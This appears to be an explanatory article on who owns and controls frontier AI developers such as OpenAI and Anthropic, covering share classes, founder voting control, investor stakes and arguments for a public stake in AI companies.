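# Who should own frontier AI, and whether the public should decide early

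## What does it mean to own a frontier AI model?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It can write, program, translate and answer questions on almost any subject, while older AI systems mostly did one job each. Only a few companies train frontier models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google. The founders, investors and boards of these companies have mostly decided who owns them, and by 2026 American politicians were disputing whether this should continue. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national stake of 50% in the major AI companies. President Donald Trump had already taken a government share in the chipmaker Intel, and *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026), a newsletter essay critical of the idea of a national stake, suggests that the two men might find common ground on it.

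The standard for "most capable" keeps rising, so legislators have instead defined frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers any general-purpose model whose training, including later refinements, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred million billion billion). A model above this threshold today may be ordinary in a few years but still legally count as a frontier model, so the law requires a state department to review the definition every year from 2027. A developer is a company or public body that trains frontier models.

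### From the model to the company

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier AI, points out that the weights amount to a single computer file. Anyone who obtains the file is in much the same position as if they had spent hundreds of millions of dollars training the model themselves.

The law gives weak support to the idea that owning a model means owning the file that contains its weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect weights in most cases, because an automatic process, not a human author, sets the individual numbers. This is a scholarly opinion, not a ruling. If it is right, a developer's hold on its model depends heavily on keeping the file secret. *Certified Safe* cites research by RAND,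 an American research institute, suggesting that even large spending on security may not stop a determined state from stealing the file.

The file is also of limited use by itself. Serving millions of customers takes enormous numbers of computers, and developers commit to paying for them years ahead. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it had committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Some of the machines belong to competitors. Anthropic pays SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, $1.25 billion a month for capacity until May 2029, and either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, according to SpaceX's prospectus, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The investment research firm PitchBook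 (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other machines would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

A buyer who acquired only the weights would still need computers, customers and engineers, and the model would be outdated as soon as competitors released better ones. The developer employs the people who can train the model's successor and holds the contracts for computing. This is why disputes over who owns frontier AI are nearly always disputes over shares in companies. Google is an awkward case because its models are part of a much larger business, and a government that wanted a share in the models alone would find none on the market.

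### The parts of ownership

Owning a company means holding several rights at once, and charters and contracts can separate them.

Cash-flow rights give their holder a share of a company's profits and of its value if somebody buys it. Investors in some developers are paying mainly for the prospect of later profits. The Tech Portal reported that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $16.96 billion. How large the profits become depends on how much of the gain from AI reaches the developer. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) considers other sources of income, such as advertising and stakes in businesses that use AI, besides tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill their customers. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would own and control a majority of a separate OpenAI Deployment Company. But a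 firm that uses AI can also build the distinctive parts of its product in-house, and the AI developer then earns only on what it still contributes. A shareholder in a developer owns part of what the developer captures, which may be much less than what AI adds to the economy.

Control rights are the power to decide what the company does, chiefly by electing directors and voting on major decisions. In Delaware, whose law governs Anthropic and many other American companies, the Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2024) sets a default of one vote per share. The Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* lets a company's charter depart from that default by creating classes of shares with full votes, limited votes or none. The number of votes can even depend on who the shareholder is. In *Colon v. Bumble, Inc* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery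 described the charter of the dating app company Bumble, under which most shares carried one vote, while those of the founder and the investment firm Blackstone carried ten. The court also explained that if a company issues non-voting shares as well, insiders can keep control whatever their economic share.

Possession of the weights depends more on who has a copy than on who has legal title. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, even if they own no shares in the developer. Usually the developer keeps the copies and lets customers use the model over the internet, but some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which is called releasing open weights. Someone who stole the weights would also possess them, despite having no right to them.

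Ownership also includes the right to sell the company or access to its models, and to refuse access. A developer that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy, and that the new holder can remove the safety mechanisms and redistribute the result. The paper acknowledges that open weights have benefits, including independent auditing and less dependence on a few providers. Open weights spread the use of AI without transferring any shares in the developer. When the developer keeps the weights, its terms can matter even to a government. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, notes that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use.

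"The owner" may therefore be several parties. Pension savers might receive most of the profit of a developer whose founders choose the directors. The weights might be stored in another company's data centre, and a government might have the power to forbid a sale abroad.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical company with 1,000 ordinary shares, each share carries one vote and an equal part of the profits. Someone with 300 shares casts 30% of the votes and receives 30% of any profit the company pays out.

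The company now adds one special share, which carries 50.1% of all votes and no profits. The ordinary shares still receive all the profit but carry only the remaining 49.9% of the votes. The holder of 300 shares therefore has 30% of that 49.9%, or just under 15% of all votes.

| Holder | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Investor with 300 ordinary shares | 30% | 14.97% |
| Holders of the other 700 ordinary shares | 70% | 34.93% |
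| Holder of the one special share | 0% | 50.1% |

If the company pays out $10 million, the investor still gets $3 million, but the investor's chance of winning a vote has changed. Under the old arrangement, the investor could have formed a majority of 501 with allies who held another 201 shares. Now no alliance of ordinary shareholders is large enough. Even a government that bought all 1,000 ordinary shares would collect every dollar of profit and still lose any simple-majority vote by 49.9% to 50.1%.

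The numbers are plausible, since Anthropic's seven co-founders vote through a single share of this kind, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Supporters of such shares think the extra votes let founders plan for the long term without chasing each quarter's share price, while many index funds and shareholder-rights campaigners object to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. For a proposal to give the public shares, the arithmetic matters more than this dispute, because a percentage of a company means little until you know which rights come with it.

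### Owning, controlling and regulating

A state can also impose duties on a company without holding any of its shares. California requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state receives information and can seek penalties, but it gets no dividends and cannot elect directors. Such regulation applies regardless of who owns the company, but only to matters the law covers, whereas a controlling shareholder can also influence decisions that legislators did not anticipate.

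A state can gain much of the control over an AI company without owning it. If a company needed official permission for each large training run and each important customer, its shareholders would keep their profits but lose much of their say in how it is run. Soft nationalisation is a gradual increase in this kind of state control, without a transfer of ownership. Nationalisation proper transfers both ownership and control to the state. Under a public option, the government leaves the private companies as they are and builds or funds its own model, which it offers alongside theirs.

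Several other arrangements transfer only some ownership rights. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, that purpose creates no duty to individual members of the public. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

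A golden share lets its holder, usually a government, veto specified decisions, such as a foreign takeover. It need not entitle the holder to any profits. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* (the TVA is the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public power body) mentions proposals for golden shares that governments could use when public safety is under threat, and separate proposals to pay citizens through non-voting shares.

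The second kind of proposal would create a public stake, meaning shares in a developer that a government or a fund holds on behalf of citizens. The holder could be a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that in some places pays citizens a dividend. The International Working Group of Sovereign Wealth Funds' *Santiago Principles*, a voluntary code from 2008, excludes central-bank currency reserves and traditional state-owned enterprises from its definition of such funds. Sovereign wealth funds now manage assets equal to about 12% of world GDP, according to Das's *Understanding the Santiago Principles*.

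### Which stakes, and which public?

People who want an early decision often say it should come before the stakes rise, but "the stakes" can mean different things. Sometimes they mean money. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and Moran put the company's value after the first trades at around $2 trillion.

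Others worry about power, including the power to shape the rules that bind the industry. This is a different complaint from the one that a few people have become very rich. Common Dreams' *If Not Taxed, Extreme Wealth From AI IPOs Will 'Enshrine Billionaire Insiders'* quotes campaigners who estimate that the AI industry spent about $79 million across 68 congressional contests in 2026. The campaigners want a wealth tax, and spending is weaker evidence of power than a law that passed or failed because of it.

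Sharing the money from a frontier model is separate from controlling its dangers. California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. A fund of non-voting shares would spread the money but give its holders no say over these dangers. A safety law might reduce them without changing who holds the wealth.

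"The public" is also ambiguous. It may mean citizens as shareholders, who gain when a developer's profits rise, or voters, who choose legislators and may prefer a slower or safer industry to a more profitable one. It may also mean the state, which in practice is the government of the day and its agencies, with their own military and diplomatic aims. A minister who uses a golden share to veto a decision acts for the state, and many voters may disagree.

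Public bodies could decide early who should own frontier AI, or leave the matter to the firms. An early decision need not mean public ownership, since a legislature could deliberately choose to keep developers private. Those who favor deciding early fear lock-in, where an arrangement becomes too costly or too well defended to change.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend government stakes in major companies and think that critics overlook the civic benefits. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that Sanders's plan would give the government major control over AI companies and a motive to keep them from ever failing. Leaving matters to the firms means relying on their promises. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes one from Dario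 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company will take as long as safety requires and will not bend "to either business or political pressure". He may well mean it, but whether a developer keeps such a promise depends on who holds its control rights, both now and after its present leaders leave.

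## Who owns the leading developers, and how has that changed?

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory with no shareholders. By December 2026 it was offering investors shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic, which seven people founded in 2021, had sold stock to the public. Many more people have money in frontier AI than five years ago, but the number who can direct a developer's decisions has grown much less, if at all.

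### OpenAI

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Unusually, investors' earnings were capped, and anything beyond the cap belonged to the original nonprofit. According to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, Microsoft became the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's technology to businesses, and its Azure service became the only cloud OpenAI could use. By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits, as The Decoder noted.

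In October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. According to OpenAI, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company at the closing, current and former employees and other investors held 47%, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held the remaining 26%. Fortune (2025) valued Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Microsoft gave up its exclusive cloud rights but kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032.

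OpenAI's restructuring leaves the nonprofit better off if the company is moderately successful, but worse off if it is enormously successful. Suppose, for illustration, that investors' total returns had been capped at $500 billion. If the company eventually paid out $2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $1.5 trillion under the old rules, but would receive 26%, or $520 billion, under the new ones. If the company paid out only $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old rules, but would receive $104 billion under the new ones.

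Critics thought the price too low. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that a fair transaction would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. OpenAI replied that the Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price passes a set level. The further the price is above that level after 15 years, the more shares the Foundation gets. The warrant restores part of the Foundation's claim on the gains if OpenAI becomes enormously successful, but how much won't be known for many years. OpenAI also emphasizes that the Foundation, which has about a quarter of the profits, kept control of the company.

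New money then came in quickly. OpenAI had raised about $6.6 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, and the Japanese investor SoftBank led a $41 billion round that closed at the end of 2025, according to Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). The institute treats the next round, in March 2026, as a result of the restructuring, which let the company sell ordinary shares to outsiders. That round raised $122 billion and valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Investors had promised most of the money by February, when OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia.

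When a company issues new shares, existing holders who don't buy any end up with a smaller percentage of the company. The March round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after all of it had arrived, so a holder with a 26% stake who bought nothing would end up with 26% × 730/852, or about 22%. Microsoft bought shares, but its stake still fell to 25% in June 2026 and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft did not explain the decline.

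The other stakes are less certain, because a private company does not have to publish its list of shareholders. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* describes an unconfirmed document that circulated in April 2026 and listed Microsoft at 26.79%, the Foundation at 25.8%, SoftBank at 11.66%, Amazon at 4.66% and Nvidia at 3.47%. The Microsoft and Foundation figures are hard to reconcile with the dilution above unless much of the promised money had not yet arrived. The SoftBank and Nvidia figures are plausible, but less reliable than a filing would be.

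A stock market listing would produce one. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing by June 2026, when its advisers said it could wait until 2027 for a valuation of $1 trillion or list sooner at a lower one. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the lower valuation a non-starter, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may delay public debut until 2027, targets $1 trillion valuation* (2026), which cited the *New York Times*. The advisers had reason for caution. OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025 on revenue of around $13 billion, and SpaceX shares had dropped nearly 24% in three trading days soon after their debut, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027*.

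OpenAI has since continued to raise money privately. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it had cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors showed less interest than it expected, and it planned to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts the amount raised at about $11 billion.

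### Anthropic

Anthropic was a company from the start. To try to solve the problem of control, its founders organised it as a public benefit corporation and later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic created a special class of stock for the trust when it closed its third main funding round in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that this stock let the trustees elect a growing number of directors over time. The founders wanted directors who could put the public purpose first when the danger, power or money involved was great.

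Meanwhile, Anthropic needed computers and took investment from Amazon and Google. Amazon invested $4 billion in 2023 and another $4 billion in 2024, and Google began with $2 billion in 2023, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Much of this money was in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares at a price agreed in advance. That price was about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year. Anthropic later sold shares to the public at $83, about 40 times the price on the earliest notes.

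Anthropic (2026) announced a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June, and trading began on 19 November. The company sold about 956 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, and some existing holders sold the rest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Another 147 million followed the next day under an option that companies usually grant the banks running a sale. Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Nvidia and other technology companies separately bought $26 billion of shares at the same price.

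The Tech Portal reported that the offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion including shares it would issue for options, notes and similar instruments. The two figures count different sets of shares, though they appear in the press as competing estimates.

Anthropic's prospectus lists five classes of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

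| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and many earlier investors | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes, as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% on general matters |
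| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Limited matters only |

Anthropic's seven founders together own roughly one-eighth of the company. According to figures in Financial Express, each holds around 240 million Class A shares, or 3.2% of that class after the sale. Together they hold about 22% of Class A, but the company also has other classes of shares. A value of $1.1 trillion at $83 a share implies about 13.3 billion shares in all, of which the founders hold 1.67 billion. Each founder's stake is worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, and each has pledged to give away 80% of it.

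The seven founders hold an eighth of the economic interest, but if they all vote together they cast about 61% of the votes on general matters. About 11% comes from their Class A shares, which give each founder 1.6% of all votes, and 50.1% comes from the Class F share. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of the seven can direct it. If no majority forms, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A founder keeps a full vote on the Class F share even after giving away 98% of his or her stock, and the share disappears only when the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

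Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Nasdaq classes it as a controlled company, which exempts it from some rules about independent directors. According to Financial Express, Anthropic expects to use one of these exemptions, for the committee that nominates directors.

The founders' share, however, decides only three of the seven board seats, and the trust elects the other four directors. In a Delaware company a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so the founders and the trust's directors could each block a sale that the other wanted. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit points out, but it can replace the directors who can.

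In October 2026 the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security scholar Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Nobody can tell from the prospectus whether four people with outside careers would overrule the founders of a trillion-dollar company. The trust's relative weight may grow, because the founders' share eventually lapses and the trust has no expiry date.

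### Google, Meta, SpaceX and a Chinese comparison

Founder control is older than frontier AI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half the votes in Alphabet, its parent company, according to Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement, mostly through shares that carry ten votes each. Millions of other people own Alphabet shares through pension plans and index funds, and receive most of the profits.

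Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is even stronger. According to Meta's 2025 proxy statement, he had about 61% of the votes with around 13% of the shares. Those figures may be out of date. According to a headline that ran beside Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026), Meta created a new class of stock after Zuckerberg told directors he might leave California, where a wealth tax could cost him billions. This suggests that a controlling shareholder can still negotiate changes to a company's share structure.

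SpaceX became a frontier developer by merging with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, early in 2026. It listed on 12 June, raising $75 billion at $135 a share and a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. Before the merger, Musk reportedly held about two-fifths of SpaceX's equity and four-fifths of its votes. The merger and listing will have changed both figures, so they indicate only the kind of control he has.

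These arrangements have become common. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies that have gone public since 1980, those with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Supporters of founder control can cite this gap as evidence, but it may equally reflect bargaining power, because the companies investors most want to own are the ones that can impose such terms.

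In China, state investors hold shares in AI developers more openly. Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, took investment in 2025 from funds owned by several city governments, including Hangzhou's and Chengdu's, and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Although these investments resemble a foreign state fund's stake in an American developer, Zhipu's government shareholders belong to the same state whose regulators must approve its chatbots before release. The state could therefore probably obtain more from Zhipu, if it insisted, than its percentage of the shares suggests.

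### Where the money came from

The founders of these companies gave up most of the profits because they could not pay for the computers. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had committed to pay $54.6 billion under hosting and computing contracts it could not cancel, while its revenue that year was under $4.6 billion. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) found that Anthropic's long-term commitments exceeded $417 billion by early 2026. They had more than doubled again by the time it listed. Few founders could cover the gap between such commitments and revenue themselves, and lenders want shareholders to take the first losses.

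Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have all bought shares in AI developers that then spend heavily on their chips or data centres. In a simplified case, a cloud company pays a developer $10 billion for shares, and the developer pays the cloud company $10 billion for computing over the next few years. The cloud company has in effect traded computing for equity, and it can also report the payments as sales. The developer gets computing it could not otherwise afford. Such deals can make both companies' accounts look healthier than outside demand alone would, and a fall in that demand would hurt the developer and its investors at the same time.

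A supplier also does not have to wait for dividends. Microsoft received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of its total sales, while its investment in the company produced a net accounting gain of only $207 million, according to Infobae. Microsoft must still pay for running the machines out of that revenue, so the comparison overstates the contracts' advantage. Even so, OpenAI owes that money before any shareholder sees a profit. Someone who owned 24% of OpenAI without the contracts would have made much less from OpenAI that year than Microsoft did.

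Anthropic's relations with its suppliers are similar. It made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and Reuters calculated that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. Both also sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic told investors that selling through them brings it customers it could not otherwise reach, but could also create conflicts of interest and damage its access to computing. Neither company has a vote at Anthropic, but both probably have some influence over it, because they supply its computing and together bring in nearly half its sales.

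Amazon seems content to own part of Anthropic without votes, and it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, the prospectus as amended two days before the listing put Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%, and Amazon's would have been 23.8% had it converted all its notes. Anthropic enlarged the sale after that filing, so the true percentages are probably a few tenths of a point lower.

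Foreign governments have also invested. GIC, a sovereign wealth fund of Singapore, has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Asianet Newsable. MGX, an investment firm backed by the Abu Dhabi government, helped lead OpenAI's March round, according to Sacra. So citizens of some countries already have a public stake in American AI, though they did not vote on it and it is much smaller than Amazon's. The amount GIC invested would buy well under 1% of Anthropic at today's valuation, but GIC bought earlier, at lower prices.

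Pension savers are harder to identify among the owners. Anthropic's prospectus names only large shareholders and those selling in the offering, so a pension fund with 2% would not appear. Accounts advised by the fund manager T. Rowe Price invested in OpenAI's round, and some of that money is presumably for retirement. Most savers, though, own developers indirectly, through companies that hold their shares. By Asianet Newsable's figures, Anthropic shares accounted for about 5% of Amazon's market value in November 2026 and nearly 4% of Alphabet's. Anthropic could itself join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and funds that track the index would then have to buy its shares whatever their managers thought of the price.

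Mergers have transferred larger stakes at once. One made SpaceX's shareholders part-owners of xAI. SpaceX then bought Cursor, the maker of a popular programming tool that relied partly on rivals' models, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it planned to end Cursor's access to its models. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. Nvidia promised to leave the site open. Neither purchase created a new frontier developer, but each put a service that many competitors used under the control of a company with its own interests in AI.

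### Wider ownership, narrow control

The table shows each developer's ownership as of the latest available figures. The entries for Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX are older than the other two.

| Developer and date | Largest known financial holders | Who can win a vote |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Microsoft 24%; Foundation 26% in October 2025, probably less now | The OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Amazon 14.7%; Google 13.7%; seven co-founders about an eighth together | Co-founders on general matters (50.1%); the trust for four of seven directors |
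| Alphabet, 2025 | Mostly funds and the public | Page and Brin (just over 50%) |
| Meta, 2025 | Mostly funds and the public; Zuckerberg about 13% | Zuckerberg (about 61%) |
| SpaceX, before merging with xAI | Musk, roughly two-fifths | Musk (about four-fifths) |

One measure of how widely profits are spread is the smallest number of holders who together own more than half of the company. At OpenAI in October 2025 that number was two, because Microsoft and the Foundation together owned 53%. If the Foundation's stake has since shrunk at the same rate as Microsoft's, it is now about 23%, and a majority requires a third holder, most likely SoftBank. At Anthropic the number is probably at least seven, because Amazon and Google together own only 28.4% and the prospectus discloses no other stake of similar size.

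One holder is enough for a majority of the votes at OpenAI, as was the case before its fundraising. One is also enough at Anthropic, though different holders control general matters and the majority of the board. At Alphabet it takes two people, and at Meta one. OpenAI secured commitments for $122 billion in a single round without giving the investors control, and Anthropic's record share sale left its founders with a voting majority that later share issues cannot dilute.

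Control may be less concentrated than this suggests. The Foundation has a board, the trust has several trustees, and Anthropic's founders must agree among themselves, so perhaps a few dozen people across the industry share the decisive votes. Directors also have legal duties, and employees can leave. These limits are real, and arguably stronger inside OpenAI and Anthropic than at Meta, where one man can outvote everyone else, but none of them came from the new shareholders.

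The number of firms at the frontier is a separate matter from how widely they are owned. The table lists five American developers, though a stricter quality standard might leave only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On either count, bringing thousands of investors into Anthropic added no competitor. In principle, ownership could become very wide even if only one firm survived, or stay with a few owners while dozens of firms competed.

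The firms on the list are also linked through ownership. Google owns part of Anthropic, its direct rival. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic and has promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, while Microsoft and Nvidia have bought shares in both. An investor in two competitors has less reason to want them to compete hard, because one company's gains can come at the other's expense. Economists disagree about how much this reduces competition in practice. Amazon's and Google's lack of votes at Anthropic should weaken the effect there, but their supply contracts strengthen it.

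Ownership of the profits will keep spreading in 2027. The shares that changed hands in November, including the banks' option and the technology companies' private purchase, made up only about 11% of Anthropic. Most earlier holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders and larger holders up to a year, although holders could sell about 3.6 billion shares sooner. As those limits expire, millions of people may end up owning a little of Anthropic, many without knowing it. Amazon's and Google's shares will gain votes if they pass to unaffiliated buyers, because Class N stock then converts to Class A, but all the Class A shares together will still carry 49.9% of the votes.

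## What claim does the public have on these companies?

Every share in a frontier developer already belongs to somebody, so anyone who wants to transfer shares to the public has to explain why the public has a claim on them. The most ambitious proposal so far, Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, would take half the stock of the largest AI companies. People who favor a public share give four main reasons: everyone's work trained the models, public money helped build them, the public bears the risks, and AI may eventually take away most people's wages.

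These reasons could all be sound and still justify different rights. People who helped make a product might deserve payment, which calls for cash-flow rights at most, but people endangered by it might deserve a say in what the company does, which calls for control rights.

Anyone who argues that the public should own part of OpenAI should either say the same of Google's search business or point to a relevant difference. Hardly anyone thinks Google owes the public shares in its search engine, though it would be worthless without web pages that other people wrote. Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed its method of ranking pages as graduate students at Stanford, partly with federal research money. The federal government got no shares. Stanford, which owned the patent, took some in exchange for a licence and later sold them for about $336 million.

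### Everyone's work trained the models

Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers built their models from books, songs, journalism, code and conversations that millions of people produced over generations.
2. They mostly took this material without permission or payment.
3. When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth.
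4. So the public should own part of the developers.

Few people dispute the first premise, and Sanders quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI in support of it. The second is true of much of the material, though developers also license some. Most of the disagreement is about the third, which has a long history. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the earth had belonged to everyone before anyone fenced it, so landowners should pay into a fund for the whole population. More recently, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl have argued that people whose data trains AI are doing a kind of work and should be paid for it.

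Sanders compares human knowledge to the oil that pays for public funds in Alaska and Norway. But Alaska had legal rights to its oil, and each barrel it sells is gone. When a developer trains a model on an old novel, everyone else can still read it. Every company uses common knowledge in this way. A drugmaker relies on two centuries of chemistry, and nobody concludes that it owes the public equity. If all large fortunes are partly a social product, that is a case for taxing all of them, including the one from Google Search.

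Unlike a search engine, which traditionally sent readers to the pages it found, a model can answer the question itself and compete with the writer. According to RadicalxChange's essay *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an internal Anthropic memo warned in 2021 that AI companies were using many people's labour while "making the human labor obsolete". The memo proposed that the people who supplied the data receive equity in the model in proportion to their contributions. RadicalxChange, which promotes shared ownership, had earlier attributed the memo to Dario Amodei, but now says its author is unknown and that Amodei wrote notes in the margin.

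This difference mainly helps the people whose work competes with the model. A novelist who loses sales has a claim for payment, and it isn't obvious why the payment should go to a national fund that also pays people who have published nothing. RadicalxChange itself separates the claims of data contributors from those of society as a whole. It wants contributors to be exempt from antitrust law so that they can bargain with developers together, as American farm cooperatives have done since 1922. No developer can easily afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free.

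Authors have so far received cash rather than shares. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to a settlement of $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books (Fortune, 2025). That was less than 1% of the company's value at the time. If the authors had taken the same amount in shares, they would probably have several times as much now, but they would have risked losing it. The settlement doesn't establish that developers must pay for training. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Settlement Resets Balance of Power for Content Creators* (2025), the judge considered the training itself fair use, which needs no permission, but objected to the pirated copies. His ruling is a limited precedent, and other courts may disagree.

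Ordinary licensing hasn't done much for creators either. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to companies that aggregate other people's work. Documented royalties for creators rounded to zero. This is a good reason to improve the deals, but not to give shares to the state.

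Payment for training data might protect creators' incomes without protecting their work. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells two creators' work and also offers AI trained on it. If the platform doesn't pay for training data, a creator who sells nothing will leave and take her data with her, so the platform keeps the price of human work low enough for her to keep selling some. If it must pay her a share of the AI revenue, she'll stay even without sales, so the platform can raise the price of human work and move her customers to the AI. Both creators earn more, but the weaker one loses all her customers, and consumers are worse off. The model assumes that creators can withdraw their data, which is hard to do after a frontier developer has trained on it.

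The collective-knowledge argument therefore supports payments to identifiable creators, possibly as cash-flow rights. It supports a much weaker claim to profits for the general public, and it is a poor basis for an American fund because people all over the world wrote the training data. It does not justify control rights for anyone, just as writing a book does not entitle an author to run the publisher, so Sanders needs another argument for the voting shares and board seats he also wants.

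### Public money helped to build them

According to Hindustan Times, Joseph Blasi, who studies employee ownership at Rutgers University, argues that the public should share in the financial returns from AI because its developers rely on public data, research and infrastructure. In an interview with ImpactAlpha, he compares today's owners to a few colonists with huge land grants from the British king. The colonists got there first, he says, but that didn't entitle them to the whole country.

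The research premise is solid. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, points out that universities produced many of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and that the internet, which supplied much of the training data, began as an open research network. But Blasi goes too far when he says that AI companies use the internet and the electrical grid "for free", because they pay for electricity and bandwidth, often heavily. Other customers may still bear part of the cost of new power lines.

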